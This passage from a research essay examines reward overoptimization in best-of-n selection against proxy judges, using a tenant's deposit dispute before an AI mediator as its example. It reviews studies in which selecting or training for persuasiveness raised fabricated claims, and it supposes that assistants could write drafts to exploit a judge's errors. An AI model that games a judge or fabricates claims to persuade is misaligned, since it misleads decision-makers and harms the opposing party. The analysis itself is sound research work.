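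With a weak judge, therefore, an ordinary user could pass the turning point using a product that quietly scores eight or ten drafts. The tenant would have no warning, because the proxy's score keeps rising. In this example, 16 drafts happens to be a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which judge they have, since it gives 90% of the best possible gain with one judge and 87% with the other. But 16 would be far too many for a judge with a larger β.

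### What moved the turning point

The size of the proxy had the clearest effect. As proxies grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and the gold score peaked later. Gao and colleagues could use this trend to predict the best attainable gold score for a proxy of a given size.

More training data also helped, although the coefficients did not follow as clean a trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons had an average prediction error of 0.686, where random guessing gives 0.693. Training on the same comparisons four times only lowered the error to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger proxies needed nearly as much data as smaller ones to do clearly better than chance, but Gao and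 colleagues say that other internal results contradicted this, so it may be peculiar to their setup.

The researchers also tested a larger drafting model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion. Its answers were better before selection and gained less from it, but their quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covered only these two sizes. If the result holds more generally, a tenant who switches to a better drafting model gets better statements but no extra protection from a poor scoring model.

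Quality also rose and then fell when Gao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the writing model to earn higher scores. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, and its results fit a different formula. The best-of-n curve therefore can't be used to predict when quality would start to fall for an assistant trained against a judge, even if the assistant's KL divergence is known.

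### Replications with open models

OpenAI had not released the models from the original experiment. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with public models while testing whether combining several reward models would reduce overoptimization. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preference data. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and they raised n to 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. The results qualitatively matched the original ones, as gold scores rose and then fell.

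Coste and colleagues also made the setup more realistic by reversing a quarter of the training labels in some runs, because human raters often disagree with one another and the original gold model never contradicted itself. Their proxies agreed with held-out preferences 60% to 75% of the time. Even without human raters, writing and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 requests took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which helps explain why so few studies go beyond a few hundred drafts.

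Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) studied much weaker proxy judges in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*. They trained three one-billion-parameter proxies on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 human preference comparisons, and a larger gold model on all 9,600. The proxies' rankings had average correlations of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36 with the gold model's. Quality improved up to a point and then declined, and they reported that the decline came beyond 32 drafts when training data was limited. They also cite work by Dubois and colleagues in which quality fell beyond 16 drafts when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

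Those correlations are similar to GPT-5's 0.27 in Landesberg's test. The two studies used different kinds of correlation and different reference scores, so with GPT-5 as the judge, quality may not start to fall near 32 drafts. But a judge that ranks answers somewhat better than chance can improve quality with a few drafts and still reduce it with more, at a number of drafts that would cost a tenant a dollar or two.

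### How much selection a given amount of data supports

Gao and colleagues had left open how the safe amount of selection grows with the data behind the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an answer from a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal curve. If K is the KL divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons that trained the judge, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as:

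√min(log M, K)

A rule that stays within K nats of ordinary drafting can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, however good the judge is. The data sets a second limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and, in this model, provide no information about any others. The most the judge can do is pick the best of these, and the expected maximum of 2M draws from a normal curve grows only like the square root of log M. Comparisons count only if they are relevant to the new request, so a judge trained on a million comparisons of recipes and computer code may have very little useful data for a deposit dispute.

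K should therefore grow at the same rate as log M. Selecting less gives up some of the available gain, while selecting more risks overoptimization. Because the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of the number of drafts, the useful number of drafts can rise quite quickly with the amount of data. The gain rises very slowly, however. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40%.

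Aouad and colleagues tested this with newer models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Llama family as the gold standard and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test requests, then recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A curve based on log M did almost as well at 99.0%, while √M explained 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. With the larger proxies, the difference between the top two curves was clearer, and √log M fit better. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

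These results concern the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues did not fit a law for the number of drafts at which the peak occurs, so their advice on how much selection to apply is based more on the theory than on the measurements. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

The law is also hard to apply to a prompted language-model judge like the tenant's, which has no obvious M. It fits better when a provider trains a scoring model on a limited number of past cases. A few hundred awards or settlements would support little selection unless the model had already learned something relevant elsewhere.

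### How often quality falls

The studies so far mostly used small reward models with little training, which makes overoptimization easier to observe. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) checked how common the problem is among reward models that developers have released. They tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers, including mathematics, science questions and programming, using 32 answers per request.

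In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as average. The six exceptions all came from one set of short programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at two drafts and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Selecting with any of three other models reduced correctness from the second draft on, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 drafts. A large judge isn't necessarily safe, since one of those three, Nemotron-340B, has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest proxy in the 2022 experiment.

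*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) derives four patterns for such tasks, and these cases match two of them. Quality can rise and then fall, or fall from the start. It can also rise steadily, or dip before it improves. The pattern depends on how the scores of right and wrong answers are distributed.

Gui and colleagues ran a second test with 256 draft answers to each mathematics problem. None of four reward models showed a statistically clear decline when it received both the question and the answer. When one of them, a Tulu model, received only the answer, correctness peaked at four drafts and had dropped by 6 points at 256. Hiding the question within the usual format produced no clear decline, so the missing question was not the whole cause. The changed format may have confused the model. An assistant could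 plausibly cause similar trouble with an otherwise sound judge by presenting the tenant's statement to it in an unusual way.

If quality stays flat or rises as drafts are added, that is reassuring only for the numbers of drafts tested. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of answers can guarantee that quality will keep rising once the number of drafts exceeds the number of answers in the set.

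### What this says about current models and advocacy

Gao and colleagues' curve comes from models several generations old, so its numbers are not a reliable guide to a 2026 assistant. The general pattern has held in newer model families, but the newer studies mostly measured dedicated reward models.

There is less evidence for language-model judges. Landesberg's tests stopped at four drafts, which is too few to reveal a later decline. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write answers to school mathematics problems that a language-model judge would accept without seeing the solution. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou reports the same pattern in programming and competition mathematics when best-of-n selection picks the answers, without training.

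In the training experiment, accuracy stayed flat, so the extra optimization raised only the judge's acceptance rate. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the models from reasoning step by step. When they could reason, the gap between acceptance and accuracy shrank to around 10 percentage points, because a model that is nearly always right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept. A deposit statement has less of this protection, since even a strong model can overstate a case when it has only the tenant's side of the facts.

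There appear to be no public measurements of the full curve with a current frontier model as judge, for general requests or for advocacy. The tasks in these experiments were instructions, mathematics and code, and none involved a writer with a stake in the verdict. Another weakness is that the gold models can share a proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Real quality can therefore peak at fewer drafts than measured quality does.

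They also warn that their results do not cover a writer that manipulates the proxy. Their models were too weak to attempt this, and they expected that the curve might no longer hold once models could. A current assistant can know, from the first draft, that an AI mediator will read the statement and what such models tend to reward. Its drafts may then contain far more text written to exploit the judge's errors than those of a 2022 model, and quality could start to fall after fewer drafts than any of these curves suggest.

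## Under what conditions does quality fall instead of levelling off?

Quality falls when the drafts a judge scores highest are worse than the ones it scores slightly lower. This requires scoring errors that are occasionally enormous or that favour bad drafts over good ones. Ordinary random error doesn't cause it. A judge can have either problem and still rank most drafts correctly.

### Random noise

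The simplest model of an imperfect judge is

score = quality + noise

where the noise is independent of quality and both follow normal curves. Gao and colleagues prove that the expected quality of a draft with a given score is then

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the quality of the tenant's drafts has a standard deviation of one point and the noise has a standard deviation of two, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4), or one fifth. A statement that scores five points above average is then only one point better in quality, on average, and the other four points are noise. The score overstates the statement's quality, but a statement that scores ten points above average is still better, on average, than one that scores five above. The fraction equals the square of the correlation between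 score and quality, so with a correlation of 0.27, only about 7% of each extra point reflects quality.

Normally distributed noise cannot produce a turning point, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall they measured must have come from noise with a different distribution or from another mechanism.

Independent noise of any shape can shrink the gain from selection to nothing, but it cannot make the average winner worse than an ordinary draft. With the same noise, a better draft always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. Gui and colleagues found that selecting with three reward models reduced correctness from the second draft on. Independent noise cannot explain that, so those models' errors must have been related to whether the answers were correct.

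The size of a judge's error matters less than which drafts it affects. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that gives every statement one point too many does no harm, as Wahi notes. A judge that doubles every score, or distorts the scale in any other way that keeps the drafts in order, is also harmless.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that pursuing a measure can break its link to the goal. The tenant's statement can illustrate all four.

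Regressional Goodhart is the noise model. Among 16 statements of similar quality, the proxy judge happens to give one an extra half point because of the order of two paragraphs, and the tenant files that one. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but quality falls only if the noise has unusually extreme values.

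Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches texts so unusual that the normal relation between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose statements with more dates and sums tend to be better supported, and the judge scores them higher. That works for ordinary statements, which contain three to ten such details. The winner of a thousand drafts contains forty, and the assistant had to guess some of them. Quality can fall sharply here, and a trial with only a few drafts would not reveal it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that typical outputs avoid the extremal kind.

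In causal Goodhart, someone acts directly on a sign of quality and so breaks its connection with quality. For example, statements that cite a numbered exhibit are usually stronger, because tenants who kept their receipts cite them as exhibits. If the tenant tells the assistant to cite exhibits in every draft, a citation no longer indicates that a receipt exists. Quality stays flat if the citations are harmless and falls if they refer to exhibits that don't exist. Choosing among finished drafts does not have this effect by itself, because causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as a change to the assistant's instructions.

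Adversarial Goodhart involves a second person with different aims. A mediator may reasonably trust parties who concede something. A tenant who knows this could pick the draft that admits to a trivial scratch on a door and denies the stained carpet. Manheim and Garrabrant explain that an adversary worsens regressional effects or creates extremal or causal ones, so adversarial Goodhart can also make quality fall. For the mediator, all best-of-n drafting by a party who only wants to win is adversarial, even if the party considers it ordinary editing.

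### How the top of the ranking sets the shape of the curve

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, reduce the question to how quality changes with a draft's rank. They replace each score with its rank u between 0 and 1, as in the derivation of the KL formula. They assume that no two drafts tie and that quality has an upper and a lower limit. If q(u) is the quality of drafts at rank u, the expected quality of the winner is

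∫₀¹ q(u) · n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The factor n uⁿ⁻¹ in the integral is the density of the winner's rank, and it concentrates near u = 1 as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold, which they define as the largest setting before true quality starts to fall, even though the proxy's score and the KL divergence keep rising. Solving for where the integral's derivative with respect to n is zero gives this threshold.

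In an invented example, a judge ranks 95% of the tenant's possible statements perfectly, with quality rising in a straight line from 0 to 0.95. The top-scoring 5% all contain the false claim that the flat was spotless, and their true quality is 0. The judge's ranks correlate with quality at 0.73, slightly better than GPT-5.2's scores did in Landesberg's test. The table compares this judge with one that has the same correlation with quality but whose errors are normally distributed noise. Gains are in standard deviations of quality.

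| Drafts (n) | Gain with normal noise | Gain when the judge is wrong about the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| 64 | 1.70 | −1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.36 | −1.57 |

With two drafts, the judges are almost equally useful. The quality of the second judge's choice peaks at four drafts, and with 16 its choice is worse than a random draft. The correlation doesn't show this.

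Khalaf and colleagues ran a similar test with 60,000 model-written responses to a single prompt. They set the proxy equal to true quality except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. When this reversal covered the top 5%, a tuned rule that does not always pick the highest-scoring response did about 10% better than best-of-n with around 50 or more drafts. The harm was milder than in the tenant's example, probably because quality declined gradually within the top 5% instead of dropping to zero.

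Khalaf and colleagues arrive at the same four patterns as Yano and colleagues and sort them by how quality changes with score at the top and bottom of the ranking.

| As n grows, quality shows | Among the lowest-scoring drafts | Among the highest-scoring drafts |
|---|---|---|
| A steady gain | Quality rises with score | Quality rises with score |
| A rise, then a fall | Quality rises with score | Quality falls with score |
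| A fall, then a rise | Quality falls with score | Quality rises with score |
| An immediate fall | Quality falls with score | Quality falls with score |

If the judge gives low scores to incoherent drafts but high scores to confident falsehoods, quality would rise and then fall as the number of drafts grows. If it always scores more confident drafts higher, and those drafts are consistently less accurate, quality would fall from the start. A fall followed by a rise is harder to picture, but it could happen if the judge scored smooth generalities above partial detail and still gave its highest scores to the few drafts with complete evidence.

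The classification needs two corrections. First, Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one turn for any bounded measure of quality, but this is too broad. If q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰⁰, the winner's expected quality rises to 0.52 at three drafts, falls to 0.17 at 100 and is back to 0.51 at 1,000. Their claim holds if quality turns at most once as rank increases. Second, the low end of the ranking matters less than the table suggests, because it determines how the formula behaves for n near zero, and real drafting starts at one. A judge in the second row can have its peak below one draft, so that expected quality falls from the first draft onward.

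If quality tends to fall as the judge's score rises among the very highest-scoring drafts, generating more drafts will eventually lower the quality of the one selected. This decline may begin only at a number of drafts that nobody would generate.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed errors can undo the benefit of selection even when they are independent of quality.

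Their theorem has three main conditions: the error is independent of quality, it is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above), and extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality. Under these conditions, as the required score rises without limit, the average quality of the drafts that reach it returns to the average of unselected drafts. This happens because a very high score is far more likely to come from an exceptional error than from an exceptional draft. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps growing.

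In the illustration below, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a variance of 3 in both columns. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has much fatter tails.

| Score above average | Expected quality with normal error | Expected quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
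| 4 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 7.50 | 0.13 |

Up to a score of about 4, the judge with heavy-tailed errors is at least as good as the one with normal errors, because most of its errors are small. But it scores roughly one draft in 900 above 10, which would almost never happen with normal errors, and those drafts are on average less than half as good as the ones that score 4.

Because the error is independent, quality falls back to the average but never below it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call an outcome weak Goodhart when excessive optimization is useless for the goal, and strong Goodhart when it is harmful. They find that which one occurs depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

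There is little evidence that real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by a small Llama model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. They also searched directly for strings with extreme scores and found none high enough to matter. They infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too, and suggest that the fall measured by Gao and colleagues came from a dependence between error and quality. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones.

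Having a language-model judge mark out of 100 prevents extreme scores, but it does not by itself change which draft best-of-n selects, because selection depends only on the order of the scores. If someone converted the heavy-tailed scores in the table to marks out of 100 and kept them in the same order, the tenant would file the same drafts. Rounding to whole marks would help somewhat, because ties at the top weaken selection. Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded scores for training, where the size of a score matters.

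### Errors that depend on quality

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of quality. If the two are jointly normal with covariance c, each extra point of score changes expected quality by

(Var(quality) + c) / (Var(quality) + Var(error) + 2c)

This is still a constant, so quality either rises with every increase in score or falls with every one. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where quality varies more than the error does, and the constant is then always positive. When the error varies more, the constant can be negative. With a quality variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of score lowers quality by a quarter of a point. The tenant's judge would behave like this if it strongly overrated confident statements and the assistant's confident statements were mostly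 careless. Joint normality can therefore explain why quality falls from the start, but not why it would rise first and then fall.

A turning point can appear even when the judge is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad drafts exactly, but for drafts within one standard deviation of the average it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. A draft that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 0.87, while one that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 0.29. Nearly all the drafts that score 4 are middling ones that got lucky, because a draft that is truly four standard deviations above average is so rare. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit for ever higher scores as 0. It is actually 1, because the luckiest middling drafts are increasingly those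 near the upper edge of the middle group.)

This could easily describe a judge of deposit claims. Thorough and hopeless statements are easy to recognize, but a plausible statement with a gap in its evidence is hard to rate.

Dependence between a judge's errors and the quality of the drafts can also do more damage than heavy tails alone. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a judge that makes its largest errors on the worst drafts, and under strong selection expected quality falls to its minimum instead of returning to average. In their example, quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so measuring the tail is not enough to tell how dangerous a judge is.

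### Is best-of-n itself at fault?

Researchers disagree about whether best-of-n is an inferior method or just needs the right number of drafts. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound how far its output falls short of a better reference writer's. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good draft. The other part grows as √n × ε, where ε is the root-mean-square difference between the judge's score and true quality on ordinary drafts.

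The bound contains a square root because best-of-n can make any particular text at most n times as likely, and so can raise the average squared error at most n-fold. A judge that is exactly right about 99% of drafts and wrong by the full length of the scale about the other 1% has an ε of 0.1 of the scale, so at 100 drafts the second part of the bound covers the whole scale. If the judge always ranks those flawed drafts first, the winner of 100 drafts is flawed 63% of the time.

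Huang and colleagues prove that the loss is about this large for some judges. They also prove that best-of-n can do worse than the best possible method, even with the ideal n, because its guaranteed loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best method's loss is proportional to ε. Ignoring constants, an ε of 0.001 gives a loss of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best method.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a different conclusion, although Block worked on both papers. They prove that when n is chosen well, no other method that only samples and scores drafts can improve on best-of-n's worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor. Their assumptions differ from the other paper's in three ways.

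| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality of the chosen text | How often the chosen text beats a fresh ordinary draft |
| Measure of the judge's error | Mean squared difference between score and true quality | How often the judge misranks two ordinary drafts, with a missed or invented tie counting as half an error |
| Distance between the reference writer and ordinary drafting | The reference writer's average probability ratio, which is tied to the chi-squared divergence | The E_M-divergence, which counts only probability in excess of M times the ordinary level |

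The measure of success explains most of the disagreement. The earlier proofs that best-of-n is inferior rely on a few rare texts that have a large effect on average quality. Those texts hardly affect a win rate, because it counts large and small wins equally. Sriraman and Block also object to squared error because it depends on the scale of the scores. A judge that doubles every score has a large squared error but still ranks the texts correctly.

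In both papers, best-of-n fails when n is too large. In Sriraman and Block's bound, the loss from the judge's mistakes grows with n times the ranking error, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The judge that was wrong about the top 5% of statements misranks about 10% of pairs, so the bound gives no guarantee beyond about ten drafts.

For the tenant, average quality is probably a better measure than win rate. A statement that destroys the tenant's credibility does far more harm than a slightly clumsy one, but a win rate would count each as a single loss. If quality is all-or-nothing, such as whether a statement is free of false claims, the two measures differ only by a constant factor, and a well-chosen n is optimal under both.

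### What a party or judge would have to measure

Whether quality falls or levels off depends on how true quality changes with score rank among drafts for the same case, especially near the top. Half the winners come from the top 16% of possible drafts by score in best-of-four, and from the top 1.1% in best-of-64. A random sample of 100 drafts would contain about one from that top 1.1%, which is too few to show whether quality is falling there.

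A mediation provider or the maker of a writing assistant could generate 2,000 statements for a test case with known facts and have the proxy judge score them all. This would cost about $80 at the token prices assumed earlier. A held-out judge would then rate the 20 highest-scoring statements and another 100 spread across the ranking, which would take a person about five hours to read. Khalaf and colleagues' integral turns those ratings into an estimate of expected quality for any n the sample covers. If the ratings have a standard deviation of one point, an average of 20 has a standard error of about 0.22 points, so the test would usually detect a drop of half a point or more among the highest-scoring statements.

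Scoring the top statements again helps to identify the cause of a drop. If their scores fall back toward the average, the judge was mostly noisy, and averaging several scores would help. If their scores stay high while the held-out judge rates them poorly, the original judge has a consistent error, and generating more drafts will select for that error more strongly.

The correlation between score and quality among the top drafts is a poor warning sign of falling quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that when score and quality are jointly normal, this correlation shrinks toward zero as selection gets stronger, even while quality keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart. In a real decline, the average quality of the top drafts falls.

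A mediator has a harder task than the party because it receives one statement and doesn't know which assistant wrote it or how many drafts the party discarded. The mediator can run the same test with a few common assistants, but another assistant's highest-scoring drafts may contain different mistakes.

Testing shows only where quality starts to fall on average across test cases. Huang and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins for an individual request. For example, tests on past deposit disputes could show that 16 drafts is usually safe, but in a new dispute the judge could still score highest the one draft that lies about the carpet.

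## What does selecting for persuasiveness do to accuracy?

The tenant's proxy judge scores how convincing a draft is, and a convincing draft can be inaccurate. In the largest relevant experiment, choosing the most persuasive of a dozen replies made some models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. Researchers who trained models to persuade, instead of only choosing among their replies, saw much larger increases in false claims.

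### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 707 political issues, with 76,977 responses from UK adults. Most participants discussed an issue with a language model that argued for a set position. They rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group.

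The selection resembled what the tenant's assistant does. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the arguing model wrote 12 candidate replies in one experiment and 20 in another, and the participant saw only the one with the largest predicted shift.

To measure accuracy, the researchers had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims and had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each one from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. The ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, although that comparison covered only 198 messages, all from one model.

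For two open Llama models, selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model's persuasion rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, gained much less. The effect was −0.08 points in the experiment with 12 candidates and +0.80 in the one with 20, for a pooled gain of 0.63. The two experiments tested different sets of models, so the difference between their results doesn't show the effect of adding eight candidates. The main results show how much selection reduced accuracy for the open models only.

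Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models gained less because their replies vary less, which leaves the scoring model little to choose between. This fits the earlier formula, in which the gain is proportional to the spread among drafts. They also note that every set of candidates came from a single prompt, and that choosing across different prompts would probably work better.

These gains are small for the amount of selection involved. One choice among 12 replies has a KL divergence of at most 1.57 nats. Seven such choices add up to at most about 11 nats, as much as one choice among about 160,000 complete conversations. A tenant who chooses once among 12 finished statements applies about a seventh as much selection. A filed statement is also a less persuasive medium than a conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and the researchers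 did not test selection on such messages.

### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the models' persuasive power to information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral reframing and an instruction to present facts and evidence. That instruction worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain request to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.76, though the 95% interval was very wide (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points.

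Accuracy fell as the number of claims grew. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. One plausible reason is that a model uses its best-supported facts first and then turns to weaker ones.

Selection had a milder effect of the same kind, adding 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models. Across all the experiments, an average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. If the open models had started from those averages, selection would have raised accurate claims from 4.7 to 5.5 per conversation and inaccurate ones from 0.90 to 1.23. A drop of about two points in the accurate share would then leave the other side with 37% more false claims to rebut.

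Density explains the effect of the prompts better than it explains the effect of selection. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 additional claims would add about 0.35 points of persuasion, or 15% of the 2.32-point gain. The scoring model's choices probably also depended on other features of the replies, such as which claims they made or how they phrased them.

Telling newer models to use facts doesn't make them all more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested this instruction on four models that argued about immigration and the US minimum wage. It made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, but with GPT-4.1 it reduced the shift in support from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Because the study tested an instruction, it doesn't show whether the number of claims itself made GPT-4.1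 less persuasive.

Information also seems to change opinions more than behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions after talking to a model. Instructing the model to use facts was among the best of eight strategies at changing attitudes, but the worst at producing signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Proposing a figure, as a mediator does, is probably more like revising an opinion than deciding whether to sign a petition, so density may still matter in the tenant's case.

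### Does fabrication itself persuade?

False claims could be a by-product of making more claims, or they could be part of what persuades people. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.51 percentage points higher than under the ordinary instruction to use facts. Persuasion fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant. Across all the experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

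This result favours the by-product explanation, but the test was weak because the model fabricated only slightly more than it had before. The result makes it unlikely that the instruction helps much, but it doesn't show how much a well-placed lie can help.

A different kind of training also suggests that accuracy and persuasiveness can change separately. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the accurate share of claims rose by 4.89 points and persuasion did not change significantly. If false claims don't themselves add persuasive force, a writing assistant could discard drafts with unsupported claims and lose little persuasiveness.

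Selecting for persuasiveness may harm accuracy more in a deposit dispute than in a political conversation. Political issues offer an almost unlimited supply of facts, while the tenant has only a lease, some dates and a few photographs. Once a draft uses all of that material, it can add claims only by repeating, inferring or inventing. A proxy judge that rewards density of claims would then favour invention, even if it gave no special credit to falsehoods.

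### Arguing from a fixed set of evidence

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, studied a case where the available facts were fixed. They used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and received a list of the evidence. In each of three rounds, it wrote an argument of about 500 words to another model, which played a juror and could not see the list. After each argument, the juror reported how likely it was to convict.

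The prosecutor model was prompted to be honest about what it presented. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for raising the probability of conviction, with a small bonus for correct formatting and nothing for accuracy.

The smaller prosecutor model raised the juror model's probability of conviction from 10% to an average of 59% before training and 96% after it. At 96%, the strength of the evidence could have very little effect on the outcome. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two settings not used in training, where a seller tried to get a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advised a patient.

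After adjusting for the case and the setup, Wei and colleagues found that false information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher probability of conviction in these trials. Logical argument was also positively associated with conviction. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the fabrications caused the convictions.

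This result may differ from that of the political experiments because the audiences were different. People bring their own knowledge to a conversation about politics, but the juror model had only the prosecutor's account. The tenant's proxy judge is in much the same position, whereas a real mediator would also hear from the landlord.

Some of the fabrication was probably unintentional, since the prosecutor models became worse at recognizing their own fabricated claims as training went on. But teaching the models to detect fabrications almost perfectly barely reduced their use of improper tactics. Penalizing those tactics directly cut them by more than half. It also limited the gain in persuasion to about a quarter, compared with about three quarters for the smaller model under unrestricted training.

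All the jurors were simulated, and the prosecutor models were small. One Qwen model served as both the juror and the auditor that identified fabrications.

### Why training goes further than choosing among drafts

Best-of-n needs many drafts to make a rare fault common. The table below illustrates this for a model that fabricates one claim per trial on average. It assumes that the number of fabrications follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent random events, and that the proxy judge always picks the draft with the most fabrications.

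| Drafts (n) | Expected fabricated claims in the chosen draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 |

Even with a thousand drafts to choose from, a judge that always picked the one with the most fabrications would get fewer than the six per trial seen after training. A real judge would sometimes prefer a draft with fewer fabrications, so the actual numbers would be lower.

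Training can apply more selection than picking one draft because each round starts from the model the previous round produced. The numbers of drafts therefore multiply, as they did when best-of-four followed training on best-of-64. Ten perfect rounds of training on best-of-two would be equivalent to choosing among 1,024 drafts, and twenty rounds to choosing among about a million. Training also affects cases the model has never seen, whereas a tenant who picks one draft leaves the assistant unchanged for the next tenant.

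The sixfold increase therefore poorly predicts what happens when someone chooses among 16 statements. It is more relevant to a company that trains a writing assistant using data on which submissions won.

### Training on the audience's favourite

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a much milder form of such training. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, election statements from candidate biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions per source text, and 20 simulated readers run on GPT-4o-mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained each model once on the winning versions. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the reasons the readers gave.

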